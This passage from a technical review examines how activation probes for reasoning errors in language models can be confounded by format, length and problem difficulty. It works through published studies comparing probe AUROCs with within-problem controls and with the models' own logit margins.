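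The theorem applies to the loss that logistic regression minimises. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the class means are equal, and that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the class. Suppose residuals in one class are −1 in 90% of cases and +9 in the rest, while those in the other class are +1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both means are zero, yet ranking by the residual gives an AUROC of 0.81. The fourth check tested the residuals only with a linear probe, so it can't support the paper's further statement that no reasoning-specific geometry remains.

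Separately, the second check probably contains a mistake, because its reported accuracy of 33.3% is too low. A classifier given only the number of options should answer "abduction" when there are two and either of the other labels when there are four. It would get all 250 αNLI questions right and half of the other 500, for an accuracy of 66.7%. A classifier gets 33.3% by always giving the same answer.

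The third check is evidence against a narrow reading of "format", because the probe separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly even though the number of options can't distinguish them. The probe may have used vocabulary, subject matter, difficulty (the model answered 73% of LogiQA questions correctly and 94% of ARC questions) or the kind of reasoning. The written traces don't settle the matter either. An agreement of 42.5% is low, but for 750 traces it is about five standard errors above chance, and the measure relies on similarity to three handwritten descriptions.

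Each kind of reasoning in this experiment comes from its own dataset, so no analysis of these 750 activations can determine whether the probe detects the kind of reasoning or the dataset. Sahoo and colleagues are right that 100% accuracy is not evidence of separate representations for the three kinds of reasoning, but they haven't shown that format explains the accuracy.

The same problem arises when right and wrong traces come from different places, such as correct solutions from a textbook and wrong ones from a model. To avoid it, Sahoo and colleagues recommend using benchmarks in which all kinds of reasoning share one format, and probing for different kinds of reasoning within a single dataset. For reasoning errors, the equivalent is to take right and wrong traces from the same model, with the same prompt and the same source of problems.

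### When removing a confound is informative

Residualising can work when the confound and the label overlap only partly. Suppose right and wrong traces are equally common and come in equal numbers from two datasets, one with mostly right traces and one with mostly wrong ones. Let p be the share of traces whose label is the usual one for their dataset. Suppose also that, along some direction, each activation is the sum of a term for correctness, a term for the dataset and noise. Regressing on the dataset removes the dataset term completely and leaves a fraction 4p(1 − p) of the difference between right and wrong traces:

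| Traces with their dataset's usual label | Difference that remains |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 100% | 0% |

If a probe still beats chance on new problems after this, differences between the dataset means can't explain its success. A failure is harder to interpret. At 95% overlap, a true difference of 2 standard deviations would shrink so much that even a probe with the ideal direction would reach an AUROC of only about 0.59, down from 0.92. With 50 test traces per class, that is within the range of chance. A report of a drop to chance should therefore include the overlap and the smallest effect the analysis could have detected.

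Length is a good candidate for regressing out of the activations because it usually overlaps only partly with correctness. But a linear regression removes only a straight-line relationship, and activations may change quickly over the first hundred tokens and slowly afterwards. Grouping traces into length bands and subtracting each band's average activation accounts for such curves, provided every band contains both correct and incorrect traces.

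Removing length may also remove part of what the experimenter is looking for, since a trace may be long because the model found a mistake and started again. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, remark that "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound". An experimenter who wants only a working error detector can leave length in, but one who claims that activations reveal more than the text has to remove it, because length can be measured from the text alone.

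Snoek and colleagues tested two ways of controlling for confounds when predicting gender from anatomical brain scans. They treated brain size as the confound, because men's brains are larger on average and a classifier could rely on size alone. The first method discarded scans until the men and women in the sample no longer differed in brain size. This inflated accuracy, because the discarded scans tended to be hard to classify. Discarding reasoning traces until right and wrong ones have equal lengths could inflate a probe's accuracy in the same way.

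The second method was regression. When Snoek and colleagues fitted it once on the whole dataset, accuracy was too low, and in some cases significantly below chance. The bias disappeared when they fitted the regression separately within each fold of the cross-validation. For reasoning traces, this means using the training problems to estimate how length affects the activations, then subtracting that effect from both the training and the test activations.

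Regressing out a confound can even add information about it. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes this effect, and *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a likely example. Predictions of two cognitive test scores improved slightly after the researchers regressed out age, sex and education, although removing information should have made them worse. The risk is greatest when the confound is strongly related to the target and there are many features.

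For example, suppose a coordinate is 0 for most traces and averages 0.1 in short traces and 0.3 in long ones. Subtracting each length band's mean leaves most short traces at exactly −0.1 and most long traces at exactly −0.3, so a nonlinear probe can infer the length band from a coordinate that barely revealed it before. The experimenter can check for this by training a nonlinear classifier to predict length from the residuals and testing it on new problems. If it succeeds, a nonlinear probe for errors could still be using length.

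## Holding the problem fixed

A probe can pass the checks for format, length and wording and still predict errors only from the problem's difficulty. Models fail more often on hard problems, and attention carries information about the prompt into every later activation, so a probe can learn to detect the problems the model usually gets wrong. Splitting the data by problem doesn't prevent this, because the test problems resemble the training problems in topic and difficulty. Such a probe predicts wrong answers well, but it gives the same score to a sound attempt and a failed attempt at the same problem.

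*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a simple case with factual questions. If a test set mixes easy questions about the years before a model's training data ended with questions about later events, nearly all of the model's correct answers will be about the earlier years. A probe for correctness can then succeed by detecting whether a question mentions 2025.

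A probe of this kind measures something about the model, since a problem that is hard for one model may be easy for another. It can support the claim that activations show which problems the model tends to fail, but not the claim that they show whether the current attempt has gone wrong.

### Splitting the AUROC by problem

Bulut divides the AUROC's pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt according to whether both are at the same problem, which gives

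pooled AUROC = L × within-problem AUROC + (1 − L) × between-problem AUROC,

where L is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem is the same for all attempts at it. Every within-problem pair is then a tie, and the within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. With one attempt per problem, L is zero.

Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and a model solves the easy ones in 90% of attempts and the hard ones in 10%. A score is 1 for any attempt at an easy problem and 0 for any attempt at a hard one. Then 90% of the correct attempts are at easy problems, and 90% of the wrong attempts are at hard problems. If we pair each correct attempt with each wrong one, the correct attempt is at an easy problem and the wrong one at a hard problem in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, so the correct attempt has the higher score. In another 18% of pairs,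 both attempts are at the same type of problem, so their scores tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

With five attempts at each of 100 such problems, there are about 250 correct and 250 wrong attempts, which form 62,500 pairs. Each problem contributes 5 × 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8 same-problem pairs on average, or 180 in total, so L is about 0.003. If a probe ordered all 180 correctly but did no better on pairs from different problems, the pooled AUROC would rise from 0.900 to 0.901. Collecting more attempts at these 100 problems barely raises L, which stays below 0.004, because the number of pairs from different problems grows almost as fast as the number from the same problem.

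Information about the attempt can still affect the pooled AUROC, because it also improves the ranking of attempts at different problems. A score that contained every outcome would reach 1. The difficulty is that the pooled figure doesn't reveal which kind of information produced it. To see this, add a signal about the attempt that is normally distributed, with the same spread for correct and wrong attempts, and strong enough for a within-problem AUROC of 0.75:

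| What the score contains | Within-problem AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Problem type only | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attempt signal only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best combination of the two | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| The outcome itself | 1 | 1 |

The score based only on the problem type has a higher pooled AUROC than the score based only on the attempt signal, even though it contains no information about the attempt. To support a claim about attempts, an experimenter can measure the within-problem AUROC directly or show that the probe improves on a good prediction from the problem alone.

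### How well difficulty alone predicts

Bulut estimated how high a pooled AUROC can get from problem difficulty alone by predicting each attempt's outcome from the pass rate of the other attempts at the same problem. On 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems, this gave an AUROC of 0.873, even though most problems had only one other attempt to predict from. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each by Llama-3.3-70B, it gave 0.917.

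Neither prediction uses the trace or the activations, yet both figures fall within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes. A pooled AUROC of 0.87 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a probe uses information about the attempt. The overlap doesn't prove that the published probes rely on difficulty, since the models and problems differ and a probe has no access to the outcomes of other attempts.

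This pass rate is a baseline only for pooled scores. If three of five attempts at a problem are correct, the pass rate of the other four attempts is 2/4 for each correct attempt and 3/4 for each wrong one. The pass rate therefore ranks every wrong attempt above every correct one, so its within-problem AUROC is 0 by construction.

### Early in the trace

The difficulty confound matters most for claims that a model's success is predictable after a few tokens. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) makes the boldest such claim, concluding that a model's "internal self-assessment" of success emerges after only a few tokens. The data were one attempt at each of 1,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, half from its two easiest levels and half from its two hardest. A logistic regression probe on the last layer had an average AUROC of 0.84 after four reasoning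 tokens.

One of the two models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. By the same calculation as in the worked example, a score based only on the easy or hard label would have an AUROC of 0.77 for this model. The probe's AUROC was lower within each group, at 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, and difficulty still varies within a group. David compared the probe with token entropy and length, which reached 0.59 at best, but not with a classifier that used only the question. The AUROC of 0.79 that Yuan and colleagues report for the first reasoning step also lacks a control for difficulty at that position.

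Bulut reconstructed David's experiment with a different model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and a public collection of 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. At the fourth token, the pooled AUROC was 0.849 (95% interval 0.735 to 0.919), based on eight attempts per problem. The within-problem AUROC, based on all 256 attempts at the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, was indistinguishable from chance. It was 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) with problems weighted by number of failures, and 0.515 (0.481 to 0.562) with problems weighted by number of correct-wrong pairs. It was also indistinguishable from chance at the other nine positions, up to token 512.

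This is strong evidence that a probe can reach a high pooled AUROC at the fourth token without any information about the attempt. The evidence is weaker for David's later positions, because the reconstruction doesn't reproduce the results there. Bulut's pooled AUROC dropped to 0.59 by token 16 and stayed near 0.55 from token 32, whereas David's remained around 0.8 to about token 100. The models differ, and David trained on about 1,200 problems, roughly ten times as many as the reconstruction. Bulut interprets the drop as a sign that information about the prompt fades as the text grows, but a probe trained on more problems might still find that information.

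A probe trained on pooled data could also miss a weak signal about the attempt because difficulty dominates its training. After seeing the main results, Bulut checked this by subtracting each problem's mean activation before training a new probe. The new probe was still at chance at token 4, but it scored 0.556 at token 32 (interval 0.522 to 0.588) and between 0.52 and 0.54 at later tokens.

Separate probes for each problem showed that the signal at token 4 varied widely. Three of the 22 problems had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92, but they accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of the three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with little or no reasoning. The evidence for the third is weaker, because its AUROC was 0.78 and the best problem in shuffled data reached as high as 0.76.

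Bulut also ran a pre-registered test, fixing the analysis before anyone looked at the test data. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, each attempted a set of MATH problems once. The question-only baseline used the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, five counts from the problem's text and which model was answering. It predicted success on the test problems with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens raised this to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with an interval from −0.054 to +0.167.

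The upper end of that interval would take the baseline almost to 1, so the test rules out very little. It used only 33 attempts at 17 problems, and the baseline already ranked Gemma's 16 attempts perfectly. The fifteen measurements were also summaries, such as the average uncertainty about the next token and the distance the activation moves from one token to the next, so a linear probe on the full activation might have found something they missed. The within-problem result on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is therefore better evidence, though it too covers only mathematics and one fairly small model in compressed form.

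On a different task, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* did find an early within-problem signal. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules, and the model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its layers four times for every token. The probe used the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Across questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.681 for a baseline that used six facts about the question and the probabilities of the generated tokens. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the interval for the gain over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

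The same probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question, with an interval from 64% to 83%. This is good evidence that the probe detects information about the attempt, though not necessarily about an error. In 185 of the 237 pairs in the whole dataset, the wrong answer went on to state its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest, so it seems mostly to detect attempts in which the model is about to answer too soon. It ranked 53% of pairs correctly on grade-school mathematics and 57% on a related version of the model, and both intervals include 50%.

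### At intermediate answers

A probe late in the trace can use much more information, including the answer itself. In the best-known study of such positions, Zhang and colleagues tested six reasoning models. They split the traces at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract and judge each intermediate answer. The probe was a small neural network, but the hyperparameter search often produced a linear one.

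The AUROC was 0.84 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH and above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, though the AIME test set has only 30 problems. A typical MATH trace contained about seven intermediate answers, so these data include right and wrong answers to the same problem. But Zhang and colleagues pooled all answers when computing the published AUROCs, and they report neither a within-problem figure nor a question-only baseline. Bulut predicts that these two controls would substantially shrink the reported differences, which anyone with the data could test.

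Some of their results suggest that the probe uses more than the problem's difficulty. When they trained a probe to predict whether the next intermediate answer would be correct, its accuracy peaked at 79% near the end of the chunk. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through, 10 points lower halfway and 5 points lower at 95%. The problem is the same throughout, so a probe with access only to difficulty should not improve so much, unless difficulty becomes easier to decode. But these figures are hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers were correct, and always predicting "correct" would come close to the peak accuracy.

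The early-stopping experiment by Zhang and colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems. Stopping the model at the first answer that the probe scored above 0.8 gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that stopped after a fixed number of answers and used a similar number of tokens. But a score that reflected only the difficulty of the problem could also beat a fixed rule. Suppose the first answer to an easy problem is right 95% of the time and further reasoning doesn't help, while on hard problems accuracy rises from 60% at the first answer to 80% at the last. If the two types are equally common, stopping at the first answer on easy problems and letting the model finish on hard ones gives 87.5% accuracy, the same as letting it finish every trace. Always stopping at the first answer gives 77.5%. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a rule that decides when to stop on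 each problem from its difficulty alone.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) adds that the MATH problems were public before the models were trained, so the probe may partly detect memorised answers. Whether a model has memorised an answer depends largely on the problem, so a within-problem comparison would also remove much of this effect.

### Between the reasoning and the answer

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, measured the within-problem AUROC directly, at the last token before the final answer. They fitted a logistic regression probe on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested it on four sets of factual questions. Each set had 1,000 questions, with ten attempts at each. The results for Qwen3-14B were:

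| Test set | Questions with mixed outcomes | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC | Within-question AUROC of answer frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 266 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| NQ-open | 361 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| SimpleQA | 158 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |

Over all four sets, the within-question AUROC was 0.650, with an interval from 0.631 to 0.669. For a second model, Ministral-3-8B, it was 0.637. Both values are well above 0.5, so the activations contain information about the attempt. The gap between the pooled and within-question figures shows how much the pooled AUROC depends on which questions the model can answer.

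Answer frequency, in the last column, is how often an answer occurs among the ten attempts. It ranked the attempts about as well as the probe for Qwen and slightly better for Ministral, at 0.669. The probe has the practical advantage of needing only one attempt. But when Xi and colleagues used the probe to choose the best of several answers, it did about as well as majority voting and far worse than a perfect selector. The task may also matter, because answering a trivia question depends mainly on recalling a fact, and an attempt that recalls the wrong one may look different from a proof with a wrong step.

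In a comparison on mathematics, Subhnil and colleagues held both the problem and the attempt fixed by comparing their confidence probe's score at the fatal step with its scores at steps in similar positions in the same trace. For the 8B model, the score was lower at the fatal step, and no difference in problem difficulty can explain that. For the 4B model, they detected no difference, but they had only about a tenth as many traces. An average drop can still be too small to locate the fatal step in a single trace, which fits their finding that no single probe beat the length rule.

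The within-problem evidence so far is therefore strongest at the end of the trace, on factual questions. It is close to zero on average early in long mathematical traces, and indirect at the intermediate answers that Zhang and colleagues studied.

### Running a within-problem test

An experimenter who wants to make a claim about attempts can build the control into the design.

1. Sample several attempts per problem, with random choice of tokens so that the attempts differ. Only problems with both correct and wrong attempts can contribute. With a pass rate of 90% or 10%, five attempts give a mixed outcome for 41% of problems and twenty attempts for 88%. A short pilot run helps to find problems of intermediate difficulty, as long as the pilot attempts don't enter the final analysis.

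2. Train the probe on differences within problems. Split the data by problem, then subtract each training problem's mean activation from its attempts. Problems with only one outcome provide no contrast and can be left out. The test activations need no such correction if the probe is linear, because subtracting a problem's mean changes the scores of all its attempts by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

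3. Compute the AUROC separately for each mixed problem in the test set, and average the results with weights chosen beforehand. The choice matters when problems differ. With 256 attempts, a problem with 128 failures has 16,384 correct-wrong pairs, while one with 18 failures has 4,284. Weighting by pairs therefore counts the first almost four times as much, and equal weights would give more influence to problems with rare failures, where Bulut found the clearest signal.

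4. Build a question-only baseline from the problem's text, topic and stated difficulty, and report how much the probe adds to it across all problems. This is the only control available when each problem has a single attempt. A stronger baseline also includes the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. When *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* added this activation, the first 48 tokens still raised the AUROC by 0.049, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.089.

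5. Score the surface baseline on the same within-problem pairs. Fixing the problem removes difficulty, but one attempt can still be shorter than another or reach its conclusion sooner.

6. Resample problems, not attempts or pairs, to find the interval. The 73 pairs in the logic experiment came from only 43 questions.

The result applies only to problems that the model solves some of the time. A probe with a within-problem AUROC of 0.5 may still help decide which problems to send to a stronger model, since that decision depends on difficulty. Choosing between two attempts at the same problem requires the within-problem signal.

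## Comparing the probe with matched examples and the model's own outputs

Two attempts at the same problem can still differ in length and wording. An experimenter can avoid this by writing the examples instead of sampling them. The model then receives a problem with a proposed answer and judges whether the answer is right. The true and false answers can be written to be alike in almost every other respect. This design also makes it easy to compare the probe with the model's own verdict and the output scores behind it. If those scores separate true answers from false ones as well as the probe does, the activations aren't needed to tell them apart.

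### Building matched examples

| Method | True candidate | False candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One edit | 3 × 24 = 72 | 3 × 24 = 62 |
| Same words, new order | Ana has more pens than Ben | Ben has more pens than Ana |
| Exchanged answers | 3 × 24 = 72; 4 × 21 = 84 | 3 × 24 = 84; 4 × 21 = 72 |

An edit can reveal which candidate is false. If most edits insert "not", a classifier can learn that candidates with "not" are usually false. Reordering the words prevents a classifier from using word counts, but one order may still be less plausible than the other, as in "the postman bit the dog".

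Exchanging answers between problems removes clues in the answers themselves. The experimenter reassigns the answers so that no problem keeps its own (a derangement). Every answer then appears once as a true candidate and once as a false one, so a score that depends only on the candidate has the same distribution in both classes and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The exchange should stay among similar problems, because an answer such as 9,000 is obviously too large for 3 × 24, and no problem should receive an answer equal to its own. It should also stay within one cross-validation fold, because leakage between folds can push the AUROC below chance.

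The experimenter can look for leftover clues by running the model on the candidate without the problem and fitting a probe to those activations. This candidate-only control is usually harder to beat than word counts because the activations also reflect how plausible the candidate is.

The planted errors in matched examples may differ from the errors a model actually makes, so a probe that detects planted errors still needs to be tested on the model's own attempts.

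### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, applied all three methods. For their main experiment, they took 30 logical structures, each a proof of 8 to 16 steps, and wrote each one out on 20 topics, which gave 600 texts. Each text contains premises, a true conclusion and a false conclusion that differs from the true one by a single change in meaning. Of these changes, 527 reverse a statement from positive to negative or back. The model is given the premises and one conclusion, and must answer YES if the conclusion follows and NO if it doesn't.

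Qwen3-0.6B answered YES in all 1,200 trials and was right in exactly half of them. Yet a logistic regression probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964 (95% interval 0.950 to 0.976) and an accuracy of 89.8%. Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a logical structure absent from its training data, and they chose the layer using only the training structures.

The wording of the examples explains part of the overall score of 0.964. A baseline that measures word overlap between the conclusion and the premises scored 0.759, and the candidate-only probe, which doesn't see the premises, scored 0.817. The candidate-only probe scored 0.933 on another set of false conclusions, made by inserting a negation by rule, so a probe hardly needs the premises to detect those. The most informative examples are 46 role swaps, which keep the same words but change who does what to whom. On these,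 the candidate-only probe scored only 0.592, while the probe with access to the premises scored 0.915. The activations therefore reflect whether the conclusion fits the premises, but less well than the overall score suggests.

The researchers then looked at the model's own output scores, or logits. The logit margin is the difference between the scores for the two possible answers:

m = score(YES) − score(NO).

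If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. The margin needs no training and no access to the model's internal layers, and it ranked true conclusions above false ones with an AUROC of 0.887. It was lower on average for false conclusions, but it was above zero in every trial, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always answered YES.

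Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised the accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Villuri and colleagues fitted this one number on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, in turn. The margin could hardly have done better. If the scores of two equally common classes are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of A allows an accuracy of at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(A) / √2 ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. That is 80% for the margin's 0.887 and 90% for the probe's 0.964. Of the 40 points between the model's answers and the probe, then, about 31 come from a badly placed threshold and only 9 require the activations.

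Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, but it relies on half of the conclusions being true. If a model made mistakes in 1% of its steps, the same rule would still flag half of all steps.

The right threshold also depends on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing and answer words, accuracy generally fell as the average margin moved further from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's AUROC changed much less. Showing Qwen3-0.6B four worked examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%, but AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have corrected the threshold more than they improved the margin's ability to separate the two classes.

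Larger models of the same family leave the probe less to add:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The probe's advantage over the margin falls from 0.076 at 0.6B to 0.008 at 8B, partly because the margin already scores 0.980 at 8B, which leaves room for an improvement of at most 0.020. The probe removes 67% of the margin's ranking errors at 0.6B and 40% at 8B, though the interval for the 8B advantage extends down to zero. In absolute terms the benefit is small. When the 4B model answered freely, it was wrong in 82 trials. The probe was right in 52 of those but wrong in about 30 that the model had judged correctly, so its accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 93.2%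 for the model.

When answering freely, the 8B model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of 1,200 trials, which lowered its accuracy to 84.8%. Comparing the probe's accuracy with this figure alone could make a formatting failure look like hidden knowledge.

### Wrong threshold, unread verdict or no verdict

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the two AUROCs together help to find the reason. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

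| Case | Logit margin | Probe | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | high | high | move the threshold |
| Verdict present but not read out | near 0.5 | high | use the activations |
| No verdict found | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | neither of these |

Only the middle row supports the claim that a model's internal computation contains a verdict that does not appear in its outputs. The results for Qwen3-0.6B on the logic task belong mostly in the top row.

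Many reports of concealment give only the model's answers and the probe's score, which aren't enough to distinguish the top row from the middle one. For example, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports that a linear probe recovered the right answer to causal questions that go against common sense with an accuracy of about 0.97, while the models' stated answers were right about half the time. Either a verdict that never reaches the output or a large bias towards one answer could produce this gap. The logit margin would help to distinguish between these explanations.

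A margin can also rank examples backwards, a failure the table omits. When Villuri and colleagues had the 4B model answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 in one arrangement, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. No threshold could correct this, but reversing the margin's sign would.

To test whether their method produces a gap where none exists, they built a maze task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes several moves, such as "3 units left", and the candidate is a statement of its final position. The false positions are the true endpoints of other walks with the same number of moves, and the candidate-only probe scored 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. On walks of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so neither separated true candidates from false ones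 well. On walks of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's advantage on these shorter walks is larger than on the logic task, and the candidate alone gives it no clue. This is the study's best evidence for a verdict, though a weak one, that is mostly absent from the outputs.

The result on long walks doesn't prove that the activations lacked the ant's position. A candidate is right when it equals the true endpoint, and one weighted sum generally can't express whether two values are equal, as with the digits that Sun and colleagues probed. The activations might encode the endpoint but not whether the candidate matches it. A probe for the endpoint itself would test this.

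### When the model writes its own answer

Most studies of reasoning errors let the model write freely. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusion themselves, and compared the probe with a text baseline that used just ten features, such as the answer's length, format and completeness.

With labels from a keyword rule, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.870 on new structures and the probe had 0.856. Two strong language models then graded the answers and agreed at least 99% of the time. With these grades as labels, the features beat the probe at 4B by 0.947 to 0.818 under a strict standard and by 0.970 to 0.837 under a lenient one. Adding the activations to the features gave no improvement. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, did better than any probe that read the activations before the answer began.

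The keyword rule also tied the labels to answer length. It accepts an answer that shares enough words with the reference, and longer answers tend to share more, so a probe can predict the label from length alone. Testing on new structures doesn't expose this, because longer answers are more likely to be accepted there too. The rule accepted 15.7% of the answers and the strict graders only 5.5%, so at least 65% of the answers the rule accepted were incorrect.

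These small models often failed by writing fragments, which is why ten crude features worked so well. A stronger model that writes complete but mistaken proofs would produce fewer such obvious signs of error. Villuri and colleagues therefore leave open whether the activations contain more information than these features, and claim only that this kind of experiment can't show that they do.

### What earlier claims compared

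The best-known statement of the opposite view is *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which reports that models may encode the correct answer and yet consistently generate a wrong one. Its probes did beat the outputs at detecting errors. The comparison included the average and the minimum of the token scores, and P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct. On three tasks, the best of these output scores and the best probe had the following AUROCs:

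| Task | Mistral-7B, outputs | Mistral-7B, probe | Llama-3-8B, outputs | Llama-3-8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| WinoBias (pronouns and gender stereotypes) | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The probes use activations from the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Output scores also improve when they are computed only on those tokens. For Mistral on mathematics, taking the minimum score over the answer tokens instead of the whole response raised the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.71. A fair comparison therefore uses the same tokens for both methods.

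When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, most of its success disappeared once they subtracted the token scores' AUROC from the probe's. The exceptions were mainly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts.

The claim about wrong answers is based on another experiment, in which the probe picked one of 30 sampled answers to each question. This improved accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions, particularly where the model showed no preference for the right answer. The experiment compared the probe with the model's single most likely response, a random choice and a majority vote, but not with choosing by token score or P(True). It therefore shows that the probe works better than choosing the most frequent answer, but not whether it works better than using the model's own scores.

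Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made a stricter comparison in *Inside-Out*. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They compared a linear probe with the best of three output scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For each question, they measured how often each method scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. This is a within-problem AUROC, except that ties count as failures.

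One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Of eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the answer's probability ranked three correctly, P(True) ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

The probe did better in all twelve combinations of three models and four question types, with an average relative improvement of 40%. The average was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

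A misplaced threshold can't explain these results. Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True) from the scores of two answer letters only, so it equals σ(m), where m is the margin between those scores, and ranks candidates exactly as the margin does. Adding a constant to every margin doesn't change that ranking. Their gap therefore corresponds to the gaps of 0.076 and 0.008 that Villuri and colleagues found between probe and margin, not to the jump from 50% to 81%. Both studies found that probes can outperform the model's outputs, but by different amounts, perhaps because Gekhman and colleagues asked for obscure facts while Villuri and colleagues supplied all the premises.

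Some of the 40% may still come from how the comparison was set up. The output score used the letters "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. Villuri and colleagues saw margins go wrong with arbitrary letters, so the words YES and NO might have given a stronger score. Also, the probe's correct training examples all matched the dataset's wording exactly, while its incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual wording more likely. A probe on the candidate answer alone would show whether the original probe had learned to prefer the dataset's style.

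The probe also had the advantage of training on 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores used none. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Liu, Casper and colleagues, studied why probes and outputs disagree about factual statements. In a talk on the paper, Casper reported that after the model was trained on examples from the same dataset, its own answers became more accurate than the probe's. Even light fitting can change which method does better. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), probes matched or beat output-based confidence at first. After Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter logistic curve to each score, the output-based scores generally had lower calibration error, although a linear probe still had the lowest squared error.

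### Another model's activations

If a probe measures something particular to one model, a probe on a different model's activations should predict the first model's correctness less well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes on activations at the last token of the question, before any answer, to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. Probes on another model's activations did about as well in most cases, since the models succeed or fail together on about 75% to 80% of questions.

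Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. The mathematics result is more informative because this test favours the model's own activations, since any sign that the other model will succeed leads to the wrong prediction. But the result covers only what can be predicted from the question. It doesn't establish whether a model's activations during an attempt contain something that another model reading the same attempt would lack.

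### Forced answers and readers of the text

Long reasoning traces allow two further comparisons at any point before the end. The experimenter can cut the trace and make the model answer immediately, or give the unfinished trace to another model. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard University and the interpretability company Goodfire, made both comparisons on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using multiple-choice questions.

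*Reasoning Theater* uses a probe to predict which of four options the model will finally choose. The probe takes a learned weighted average of the activations of all tokens so far. According to Goodfire's summary of the paper, the best probe of this kind was right 87.98% of the time on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, averaged over all positions in the trace. Linear probes on single tokens were right at most 31.85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

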